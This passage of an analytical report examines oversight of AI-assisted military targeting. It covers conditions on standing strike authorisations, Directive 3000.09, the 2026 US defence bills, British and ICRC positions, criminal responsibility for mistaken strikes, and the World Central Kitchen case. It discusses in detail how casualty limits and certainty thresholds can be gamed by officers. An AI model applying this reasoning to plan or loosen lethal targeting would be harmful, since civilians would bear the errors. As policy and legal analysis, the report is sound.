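| Narrow category | A permission meant for rocket crews spreads to couriers and cousins | Most strikes rely on the vaguest term in the order, such as "affiliate" |
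| Minimum certainty | Officers attack people on weak evidence | The cut-off drops whenever the list runs short |
| Casualty limit | A junior officer accepts deaths that a superior would refuse | Estimates bunch just below the limit |
| Referral of doubtful cases | Officers treat an unusual case as routine | Officers refer almost nothing, or almost every referral comes back approved |
| Random audit | The same mistake recurs unnoticed | Auditors find no errors, or find them and nothing changes |
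| Power to stop | An attack goes ahead after the facts have changed | Nobody has ever used it, even in exercises |

An expiry date is useful because the permission ends unless the commander renews it. How long the permission should last depends on how quickly the information behind it becomes outdated. An airfield will be in the same place next year, but families in a bombed city may move every few weeks, so a permission based on home addresses should last weeks at most. The limit on area has to apply to the place of the attack. If it applies only to where the target lives, officers can track his phone to a crowded market in another town and attack him there without breaching the order.

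A minimum certainty level needs testing in the conditions where the army will use the software. In early tests of the Maven Smart System, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A cut-off that staff chose in July may therefore correspond to a very different error rate in January. A bill by US senator Elissa Slotkin would require proof that the error rates of AI systems used in applying force do not exceed those of trained human operators, a standard that Maven would have failed in those tests even without snow.

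An inspector can use the records to check whether staff are following a casualty limit. Suppose the limit is two expected deaths, and a month's files contain 60 estimates of exactly two but only three estimates of three. The number of people in the houses would not produce such a sharp drop just above the limit, so staff are probably lowering their estimates to keep strikes within it. The inspector should also compare the estimates with the number of people who died.

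Referral works only if somebody recognises that a case is doubtful. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require staff to send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review, which helps when the software's score is low but not when it gives a wrong identification a high score. The order should therefore also list facts that trigger a referral whatever the score, such as all the evidence coming from one phone or another resident having the same name.

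An operator cannot reliably use the power to stop an attack if she is watching more attacks than she can examine, and she cannot use it at all if the radio link fails. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would bar an unmanned weapon that has lost contact from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator has not already chosen.

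Several conditions can also fail together. If an army uses a man's phone to score him, to establish that he is at home and to estimate who is with him, one error about the phone can lead it to misjudge all three conditions.

### A loose authorisation and a tight one

The two invented authorisations below use the same software in the same region.

| | Loose | Tight |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any member of the armed group | Members of its rocket crews and their commanders |
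| Evidence | A score of 80 or more | A score of 80 or more, and evidence of a combat role from two independent sources |
| Where | The whole region | One district |
| Until when | Further orders | 30 days, after which it lapses |
| Civilian deaths | Up to five per strike | Up to one per strike and 20 in total, with an assessment of each strike |
| Doubtful cases | The duty officer decides | A senior officer reads the file |
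| Audit | None | One name in ten, at random |
| Who can stop a strike | The duty officer | Anyone who controls the weapon or is watching the target |

Suppose the software scores 1,000 people in the region at 80 or more, and 850 of them belong to the group. The loose order exposes all 1,000 to attack, including the 150 who do not belong. It also permits up to 5,000 civilian deaths, though nobody had to consider or approve that total.

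The tight order covers far fewer people. Of the 1,000 people, 400 live in the district, and staff have the required evidence of a combat role for 120 of them. That evidence is right about 114 and wrong about six. Twenty of the 120 files, including four of the six mistaken ones, contain some reason for doubt, such as a second-hand phone. A senior officer decides those 20 cases. Duty officers may order strikes on the other 100 people, 98 of whom actually serve in rocket crews.

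The tight order leaves out 752 of the group's 850 members, but the commander can still nominate any of them for case-by-case approval, and most are not about to fire anything. If a senior officer spends an hour on each doubtful file, the referrals add only 20 hours of work a month.

An audit of ten names is too small to measure the list's accuracy. If two of 100 names are mistakes, the sample has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if an informant started selling false tips and the number of mistakes rose to 20, that chance would be about 90 percent. The auditors would still have to recognise a mistake, and the order should specify what happens when they do, for example that strikes stop until staff have rechecked the list.

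The loose order permits a strike on the phone repairer as long as the estimate for his house is five deaths or fewer. The tight order does not, because his calls show whom he knows but nothing about a combat role. He would lose that protection if the conditions were gradually relaxed. Commanders might renew the order every month for a year, add neighbouring districts, and count two reports from one informant as independent sources. Each change looks small, but together they would make the tight order permit much of what the loose one does.

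### What Directive 3000.09 lets an operator select

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, includes several of these conditions. It requires a weapon with autonomous functions to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intended, and to stop attacking or request further instructions if it cannot. It sets no numerical minimum for certainty and no limit on civilian deaths.

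The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this does not mean that a person must decide on each target. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town, but the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a particular level was inappropriate.

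Under the directive's more precise definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its examples of a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. An operator who selects a formation therefore approves an attack on every tank in it without deciding on any tank individually, so the selection is a small standing authorisation.

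The directive does not set a clear limit on how large a group can be. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that a class such as "any hostile soldier" would be too broad. Schiff's bill would set a limit by excluding any "general class of targets" from the definition. Everyone in a district with a score above 80 is surely a general class. The present directive would treat a weapon that hunted such people by itself as autonomous, but would not ban it. Senior officials would normally have to review the weapon before development and again before use.

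The Pentagon can also waive the directive's safeguards. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for 2026 requires it to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, stating which weapon is covered, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. This requirement does not give legislators a way to refuse a waiver.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

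On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to clear away needless obstacles to fielding AI quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) points out that the memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would conduct it. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

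Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance that describes how staff choose and approve targets. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet that relayed the report, the doctrine keeps the present rule that people initiate action but describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. The reasons given are the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI, which might require fully autonomous systems. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision resulted from years of study.

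According to this account, the doctrine anticipates a change to people only monitoring attacks, but does not order it. The change would still be large, because attacks that nobody has time to examine would go ahead instead of waiting. An authorisation written for the present arrangement would then permit many more unexamined strikes, even if its wording stayed the same.

### The 2027 defence bill

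Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. Committees in both chambers put provisions on military AI into their drafts for 2027, and the two drafts differ in how much they leave the Pentagon to decide.

The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place, which would make audits much easier. The draft would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, although the department's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

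A commander who sets the conditions for strikes in advance and accepts responsibility for the results could plausibly comply with the Senate text. Supporters have presented the text as a barrier against taking people out of the decision, and an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. But Liang notes that the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Small Wars Journal report that the amendment would effectively override the president's memorandum therefore seems too strong. Responsible Statecraft quotes the objection that a requirement for appropriate judgement means little if nobody defines "appropriate".

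The House committee's draft is shorter and more deferential, but it would go further in one respect by extending the directive to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a big change. He argued that the many kinds of experts on a traditional planning staff check one another, while it is almost impossible to see how AI software reached its answer. William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also wanted oversight but warned that the restrictions would have to loosen promptly as the software improved.

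None of this was law in early December. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that the full Senate never passed its own version, and that a vote to begin debating it failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the Senate committee's draft and the House bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels. No section heading in its titles on procurement and research mentions human judgement over the use of force, so any such provision kept in the negotiated text must be elsewhere in the bill.

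Just Security's comparison of the Senate bills found that even the strongest require human authority without specifying how much time, information or independence a person needs to exercise it. An officer who validates hundreds of recommendations in a shift could comply with most of the bills.

### British policy

Britain's main statement is the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it does not rule out AI in weapons. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which the ministry says could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set for the system beforehand.

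British policy therefore accepts a standing authorisation as a form of human control more openly than the American directive does. What those limits must be depends on the context, so the phrase has the same weakness as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The paper's general principles, which include human responsibility and an understanding of how a system works, apply to all the ministry's AI, as does a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. Both cover software that recommends targets, as well as weapons themselves, but neither requires a new decision about each person on a list.

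### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It objects on ethical grounds to letting sensor data and software trigger a person's death. It also doubts that a machine can reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, or detect that a fighter is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits that closely resemble the conditions on a tight authorisation. They cover what the weapon may target, where and for how long it may operate, how much force it may use, and whether an operator can intervene. The ICRC would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present.

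States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

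Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether the result should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Any one state can still block the outcome, so a binding rule before 2029 looks unlikely. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind states that did not join.

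### Rules for software that only recommends

| Text | Standing in early December 2026 | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version apparently in force, update overdue | No, only weapons |
| Presidential memorandum of 5 June | In force | Yes, but mainly to speed up their use |
| Revised American targeting doctrine | Reportedly adopted | Yes, as part of the targeting process |
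| Senate committee's provisions | Not law | Its sections cover autonomous weapons and military AI, with most detail on weapons |
| House committee's provision | Not law | Yes, explicitly |
| British policy of 2022 | Published policy | Yes in its general principles; the rule on human involvement concerns weapons |
| Red Cross proposal | Not adopted by states | No |
| Geneva talks | Two more years of drafting | No, the mandate concerns autonomous weapons |

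The most specific limits are in the texts about weapons, but the reported use of Lavender involved a database and officers who ordered strikes. An army could obey a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people and still bomb everyone who scored above a cut-off, provided an officer gave each order. The army would still have to verify each target and weigh civilian harm, as in any strike, but none of the proposed limits on time, area or target type would apply.

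The definition in Schiff's bill appears to leave this gap. It covers AI that generates, prioritises or recommends targets, which seems to describe Lavender, but only when that AI is in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A separate database that passes names to an officer would probably fall outside the bill. The House committee's wording would include the database, because it depends on whether the software influences a decision about force.

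Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement from a British campaign group, calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed rules for it. The group wants those rules to prevent such software from being the main basis for life-and-death decisions, and to make states disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. It also proposes that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. It is hard to see how that right would work against an enemy's intelligence service, which collects phone records without consent. Disclosure is more realistic, since a legislature can demand it from its own armed forces without an international agreement.

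## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose the phone repairer never belonged to the armed group. A strike on his house kills him and his mother, and a month later his shop's receipts show that the calls that raised his score were for work. An investigator would have to find out what each person involved decided and knew.

| Person | What this person decided | What this person knew | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
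| Head of the software team | Which signs raise a score | Error rates in tests, nothing about this man | Training data, software version, test results |
| Commander, under a standing authorisation | That a score of 80 is enough and two civilian deaths are acceptable | That a sample of the list was 90 percent correct | The signed order and the legal advice |
| Duty officer, under a standing authorisation | That this case met the conditions | A score, an address and an estimate of one civilian death | A log entry |
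| Reviewer, under case-by-case approval | That this man was a lawful target and the strike was proportionate | Whatever she opened in his file | Her approval, and her reasons if she wrote any |
| Drone operator | That this was the right house | What the camera showed | Video and radio recordings |

The investigator can ask the reviewer why she decided that this man was a fighter if the strike required case-by-case approval, but nobody made that decision if the strike went ahead under the standing authorisation.

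### The author of a rule and the name on an approval

A standing authorisation still helps the investigator, because a senior officer signed it and its terms are on paper. The investigator can ask whether a cut-off of 80 was defensible and look for other people who died because of the same flaw. The commander will reply that the rule was reasonable on the whole and that he had never heard of the phone repairer.

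Case-by-case approval makes it possible to identify who approved a strike, but that person may not have been able to prevent the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her 2019 paper, Elish describes how the human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots with a situation they did not understand.

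A reviewer who had ten minutes and access to the call records, but did not open them, deserves much of the blame for a wrongful strike, far more than one who had 20 seconds and orders to check only that the target was male.

The dispute over Lavender shows how blame can shift to lower ranks. Three officers told the Times that some Israeli units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because the database listed him. The army said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did this. By that account, such an analyst broke the rules, but if the practice was approved, as Abraham's sources said, the responsibility lies with whoever approved it.

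An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from a partner country's software with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer, and nobody has told them whether their own country's targeting standard or the partner's applies. They improvise some questions and authorise the strike, which goes well, but the author attributes this to luck. Australia has published no standard for commanders who act on such recommendations, although they remain responsible for software they did not build and cannot fully audit. The author does not treat this as an excuse and reminds readers that commanders can refuse.

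In April 2026 a coalition of religious groups asked Congress to require a person to examine each target that AI recommends, confirm that the choice complies with the rules of war and expressly authorise the strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published their letter. Five months later, witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

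The letter and the testimony are compatible because the letter asks for an examination as well as a signature. If Congress required only the signature, responsibility would look clearer, but the signer would have no more influence over who dies.

### When a mistake is a crime

A strike can break the laws of war without being a war crime. Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that a violation makes the state responsible, whereas a war crime makes an individual criminally responsible. The strike that killed the phone repairer was a violation if someone could feasibly have checked his records and nobody did. To convict anyone of a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove that person's state of mind.

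The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The accused must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the Court's judges interpret as virtual certainty. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Court, but the Court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member.

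Some courts accept recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as a guilty state of mind. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough.

A mistake of fact is a defence under the Rome Statute if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A duty officer who believed the phone repairer was a fighter did not intend to attack a civilian, even if she was careless. If she doubted the score and ordered the strike anyway, she might be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach but probably not under the Rome Statute. In the Galić case, prosecutors also had to show that no reasonable person could have taken the victim for a combatant.

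American practice has tended towards the narrower view. In October 2015 an American aircraft fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for another building, and 42 people died. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

### What an officer knows if one name in ten is wrong

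Suppose an officer knows that one person in ten on the list is misidentified. When she orders the strike on the phone repairer, she knows there is a 10 percent risk that he is not a fighter, but she does not know that he is a civilian.

The position of someone who authorises many strikes is less clear. If each identification has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n victims was misidentified is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent for ten victims and 99 percent for 44. A commander who authorises strikes on 1,000 people can be virtually certain that some of those killed will be outside the group, and should expect about 100 such deaths.

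A prosecutor could argue that a commander who expects some people to die by mistake acts with knowledge, even without being able to say which people. In the same way, a man who bombs a crowded bus knows that he will kill passengers, even if he does not know their names.

The defence has two good answers. First, the commander directed each attack at someone who was probably a fighter, whereas the bomber meant to kill whoever was on the bus. Second, the prosecutor's argument would make almost every war a crime, because a general who sends 100,000 soldiers into a city can be certain that some will shoot civilians by mistake. In 2012 the American law professor Kenneth Simons discussed the similar case of a company that builds skyscrapers knowing that some workers will be badly hurt. He observed that the law usually treats such statistical knowledge as much less serious than knowing that a particular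 act will injure a particular person.

The defence should probably win on the charge of knowledge, since the one-in-ten figure gave the officer no specific information about the phone repairer. The figure still matters to a charge of recklessness, because she cannot claim she was unaware of the risk. If checking his call records for ten minutes would have removed much of that risk, taking it is hard to justify.

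The answer changes if officers know more about some people on the list, such as those in the earlier invented example who had only a 7 percent chance of being members. An officer who has seen that figure and attacks one of them believes the target is probably a civilian, so she cannot plead an honest mistake. A 93 percent chance that the target is a civilian may still fall short of virtual certainty. But a commander who selects this group for attack is choosing people he believes are nearly all civilians, which comes close to directing attacks against civilians.

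### What a commander answers for

The doctrine of command responsibility can make a commander guilty of crimes he did not order. The Rome Statute applies it to a commander who had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known they were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I contain similar duties. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so a commander who never had the automated target list tested could not rely on his ignorance.

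Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Under a standing authorisation, a duty officer who honestly applied the order may have committed none, in which case her commander is not liable under the doctrine. The more mechanical her task, the less likely she is to have had criminal intent. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with committing the crime through her, which the Rome Statute allows even if she is innocent. But they would then have to prove his own intent and knowledge, not just that he should have known.

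Under case-by-case approval, the doctrine of command responsibility applies more easily if reviewers are reckless. If an audit shows the commander that they approve almost everything without reading it, he has notice of the problem and must act on it.

Establishing responsibility outside the criminal courts requires less proof. A military can reprimand officers or remove them from their posts without finding that they committed a crime. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty or each of the five people in the table knew too little to be blamed.

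Treaties also oblige a state that breaks the laws of war to pay compensation, but governments normally make these claims against each other, and families can rarely enforce them. Israeli law largely exempts the state from civil claims over acts of war. The United States sometimes makes condolence payments without admitting legal liability. After the Kunduz strike, it paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured. A family can therefore receive money without learning who decided to strike or why.

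### The World Central Kitchen strike

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones struck three vehicles of the food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. There is no report that automated identification was involved. Officers decided to attack these particular vehicles, so the case tests how well an investigation can assign responsibility when it is known who made the decision.

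Australia, which lost a citizen in the strike, sent former defence chief Mark Binskin to Israel as a special adviser. The Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) published his findings in *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). A guard on an aid truck fired into the air, and brigade officers watching drone video concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. They asked to attack the escort vehicles outside a warehouse, but higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then prohibited further strikes around aid convoys that night.

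When the WCK vehicles drove away, the brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that they could now attack the vehicles. A drone operator also mistakenly thought he had seen a driver put a gun in one of them. The three strikes took about four minutes, and after each of the first two, survivors moved to the next vehicle. The vehicle carrying the suspected gunmen had driven off in another direction, and nobody attacked it.

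World Central Kitchen had given the army its route, details of its vehicles and photographs of its staff. Those details never reached the brigade or the drone operator, who also could not see the charity's logos on the vehicle roofs in the dark. The officers who decided to strike therefore lacked information held elsewhere in the army that would have saved the aid workers. Criminal law deals poorly with knowledge divided in this way, because a prosecutor has to prove what one person knew and cannot combine what several people knew separately.

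The army's fact-finding team finished in less than 72 hours. It found that the first strike resulted from a misidentification and that the attacks on the second and third vehicles broke the army's rules. The chief of the general staff dismissed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers.

More than two years later, in August 2026, military prosecutors closed the case without a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) acknowledges "serious failures" in how officers concluded that Hamas was in the vehicles, but finds no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

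This account differs from Binskin's on the convoy's route, its guards and the dismissed major's job. The difference over the route matters most. The army now cites the vehicles' departure from the agreed route among the circumstances that led officers to believe Hamas was inside, but in 2024 the head of the fact-finding team told Binskin that the army discovered a departure only later and that it had played no part. Officers cannot have relied on a fact that the army discovered afterwards. The army also describes the guards as armed, while Binskin reports that WCK had arranged unarmed ones, even though one of them fired a weapon. Binskin's report identifies the major as the fire support commander who guided the strikes, while the army's statement calls him the humanitarian assistance officer, which may be a translation error.

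Britain, Canada and Australia called Israel's closure of its probe into the killing of seven World Central Kitchen (WCK) aid workers "shameful" in a joint statement published by DFAT. WCK wants an independent investigation because it thinks the army "cannot credibly investigate its own conduct" (Chatelle, 2026, *Israel slammed for closing probe into killing of seven World Central Kitchen*). Israel's foreign ministry defended the decision and stressed the country's commitment to international law (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Israel defends decision to close probe into Amalthea aid worker killings*).

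The officers probably believed they were attacking Hamas, so a conviction for intentionally attacking civilians would be unlikely. The conclusion that there was nothing to investigate is harder to understand, because the brigade staff attacked despite their division commander's direction, in a zone where they needed his approval, and then kept firing in breach of the rules.

### What the army's reviews have produced

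In December 2024 the army told the Times that a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. The newspaper knew of only two officers who had lost their posts over the air campaign, both because of the WCK strike, and nobody had been charged. Eleven officers said reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

By August 2026 the army's fact-finding body had completed about 150 reviews, and prosecutors announced decisions in five of them. They opened criminal investigations into the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics in January 2024, and into the shooting of 15 people, including medical workers, in March 2025. They closed the other three, which were the WCK case and two cases involving staff of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In one of the MSF cases, soldiers shelled a building without up-to-date information showing that it belonged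 to the charity. MSF's *Statement on Israeli Military's decision to deny a criminal investigation* concludes that there is no prospect of accountability within the Israeli legal system.

None of the five cases concerns the bombing of a house to kill a listed fighter, the kind of strike the Lavender testimony describes. According to PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*, the announcement also left out other killings Israel had promised to investigate, such as the hospital strikes that killed five journalists in August 2025.

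Schmitt counts ten soldiers indicted during the war and two convicted at trial, one for theft and one for mistreating detainees. By August 2024 prosecutors had ordered 74 criminal investigations, but these included matters such as the treatment of detainees and damage to property. There is no public record of a conviction for choosing the wrong target.

Critics see this as the system's purpose. Dan Owen of the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din argues in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026) that a few prominent investigations create an appearance of accountability. They also help Israel argue that the International Criminal Court should not intervene, because the Court defers to genuine national proceedings. Of the 664 incidents in Gaza referred to the fact-finding body before October 2023, 41 (6 percent) led to criminal investigations.

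Schmitt takes no position on the results but describes real safeguards. Israeli military lawyers answer to other lawyers, not to the commanders they advise, and the Supreme Court can review decisions not to investigate. Soldiers' statements to the fact-finding body are privileged to encourage them to be open. Criminal investigators may look for the same evidence by other means, but Owen points out that memories can fade and evidence can disappear during the extra fact-finding stage.

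The army told The Independent that it needs information beyond a regrettable outcome to suspect a crime, because lawful operations can also have such outcomes. This is legally correct, and a low rate of prosecution does not prove a cover-up. But the argument depends on the army looking for that information. If staff do not establish who died in a house, they will rarely find a reason to suspect that the strike was wrong. Outsiders face a similar problem with the school in Minab, because the Pentagon has not released its report.

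### The records an investigator would need

Under either arrangement, an investigator needs the software version, the target's score on the day of the strike, the data behind that score, the estimate of civilian deaths, and video and audio recordings of the strike. Binskin watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video of the World Central Kitchen convoy, but it had no audio, so he could not hear what the operators said as they made their decisions. The other records an investigator needs depend on whether the strike was made under a standing authorisation or approved individually.

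| Question | Standing authorisation | Case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms? | The order, its drafts and renewals, and the legal advice | The reviewers' instructions, including anything they could skip |
| What did the senior officer know about errors? | Test results he saw before signing, and any later audits | Tests of how many mistakes the reviewers catch |
| What did the last officer check? | A log showing how each condition was met | Which records she opened, for how long, and her reasons |
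| Could she have refused? | Her power to refer or stop a strike, and how often officers used it | Refusal rates, and what happened to officers who refused |
| Who else was affected? | Every strike under the same order | Every strike the same reviewer approved |

An article on The Cove proposes that Australian units keep a record of each strike based on an AI recommendation. The record would name the model, its stated confidence, the evidence used for verification and any known problem with the training data. The operator would read out the main items, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. These acknowledgements would also show later what the commander had heard.

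Software can create most of these records, but a reviewer has to write down her own reasons. One sentence would be enough, such as "calls to four known members, no evidence of a combat role". An officer who had to write that about the phone repairer might notice that it was a reason not to attack him.

Under a standing authorisation, the most important records may be months older than the strike, so the army has to keep the order and the records of the tests that supported it for as long as anyone might investigate. Under both arrangements, staff also have to record who was actually killed. Otherwise, a phone repairer mistaken for a militant stays in the files as a dead militant, and nobody opens an investigation.
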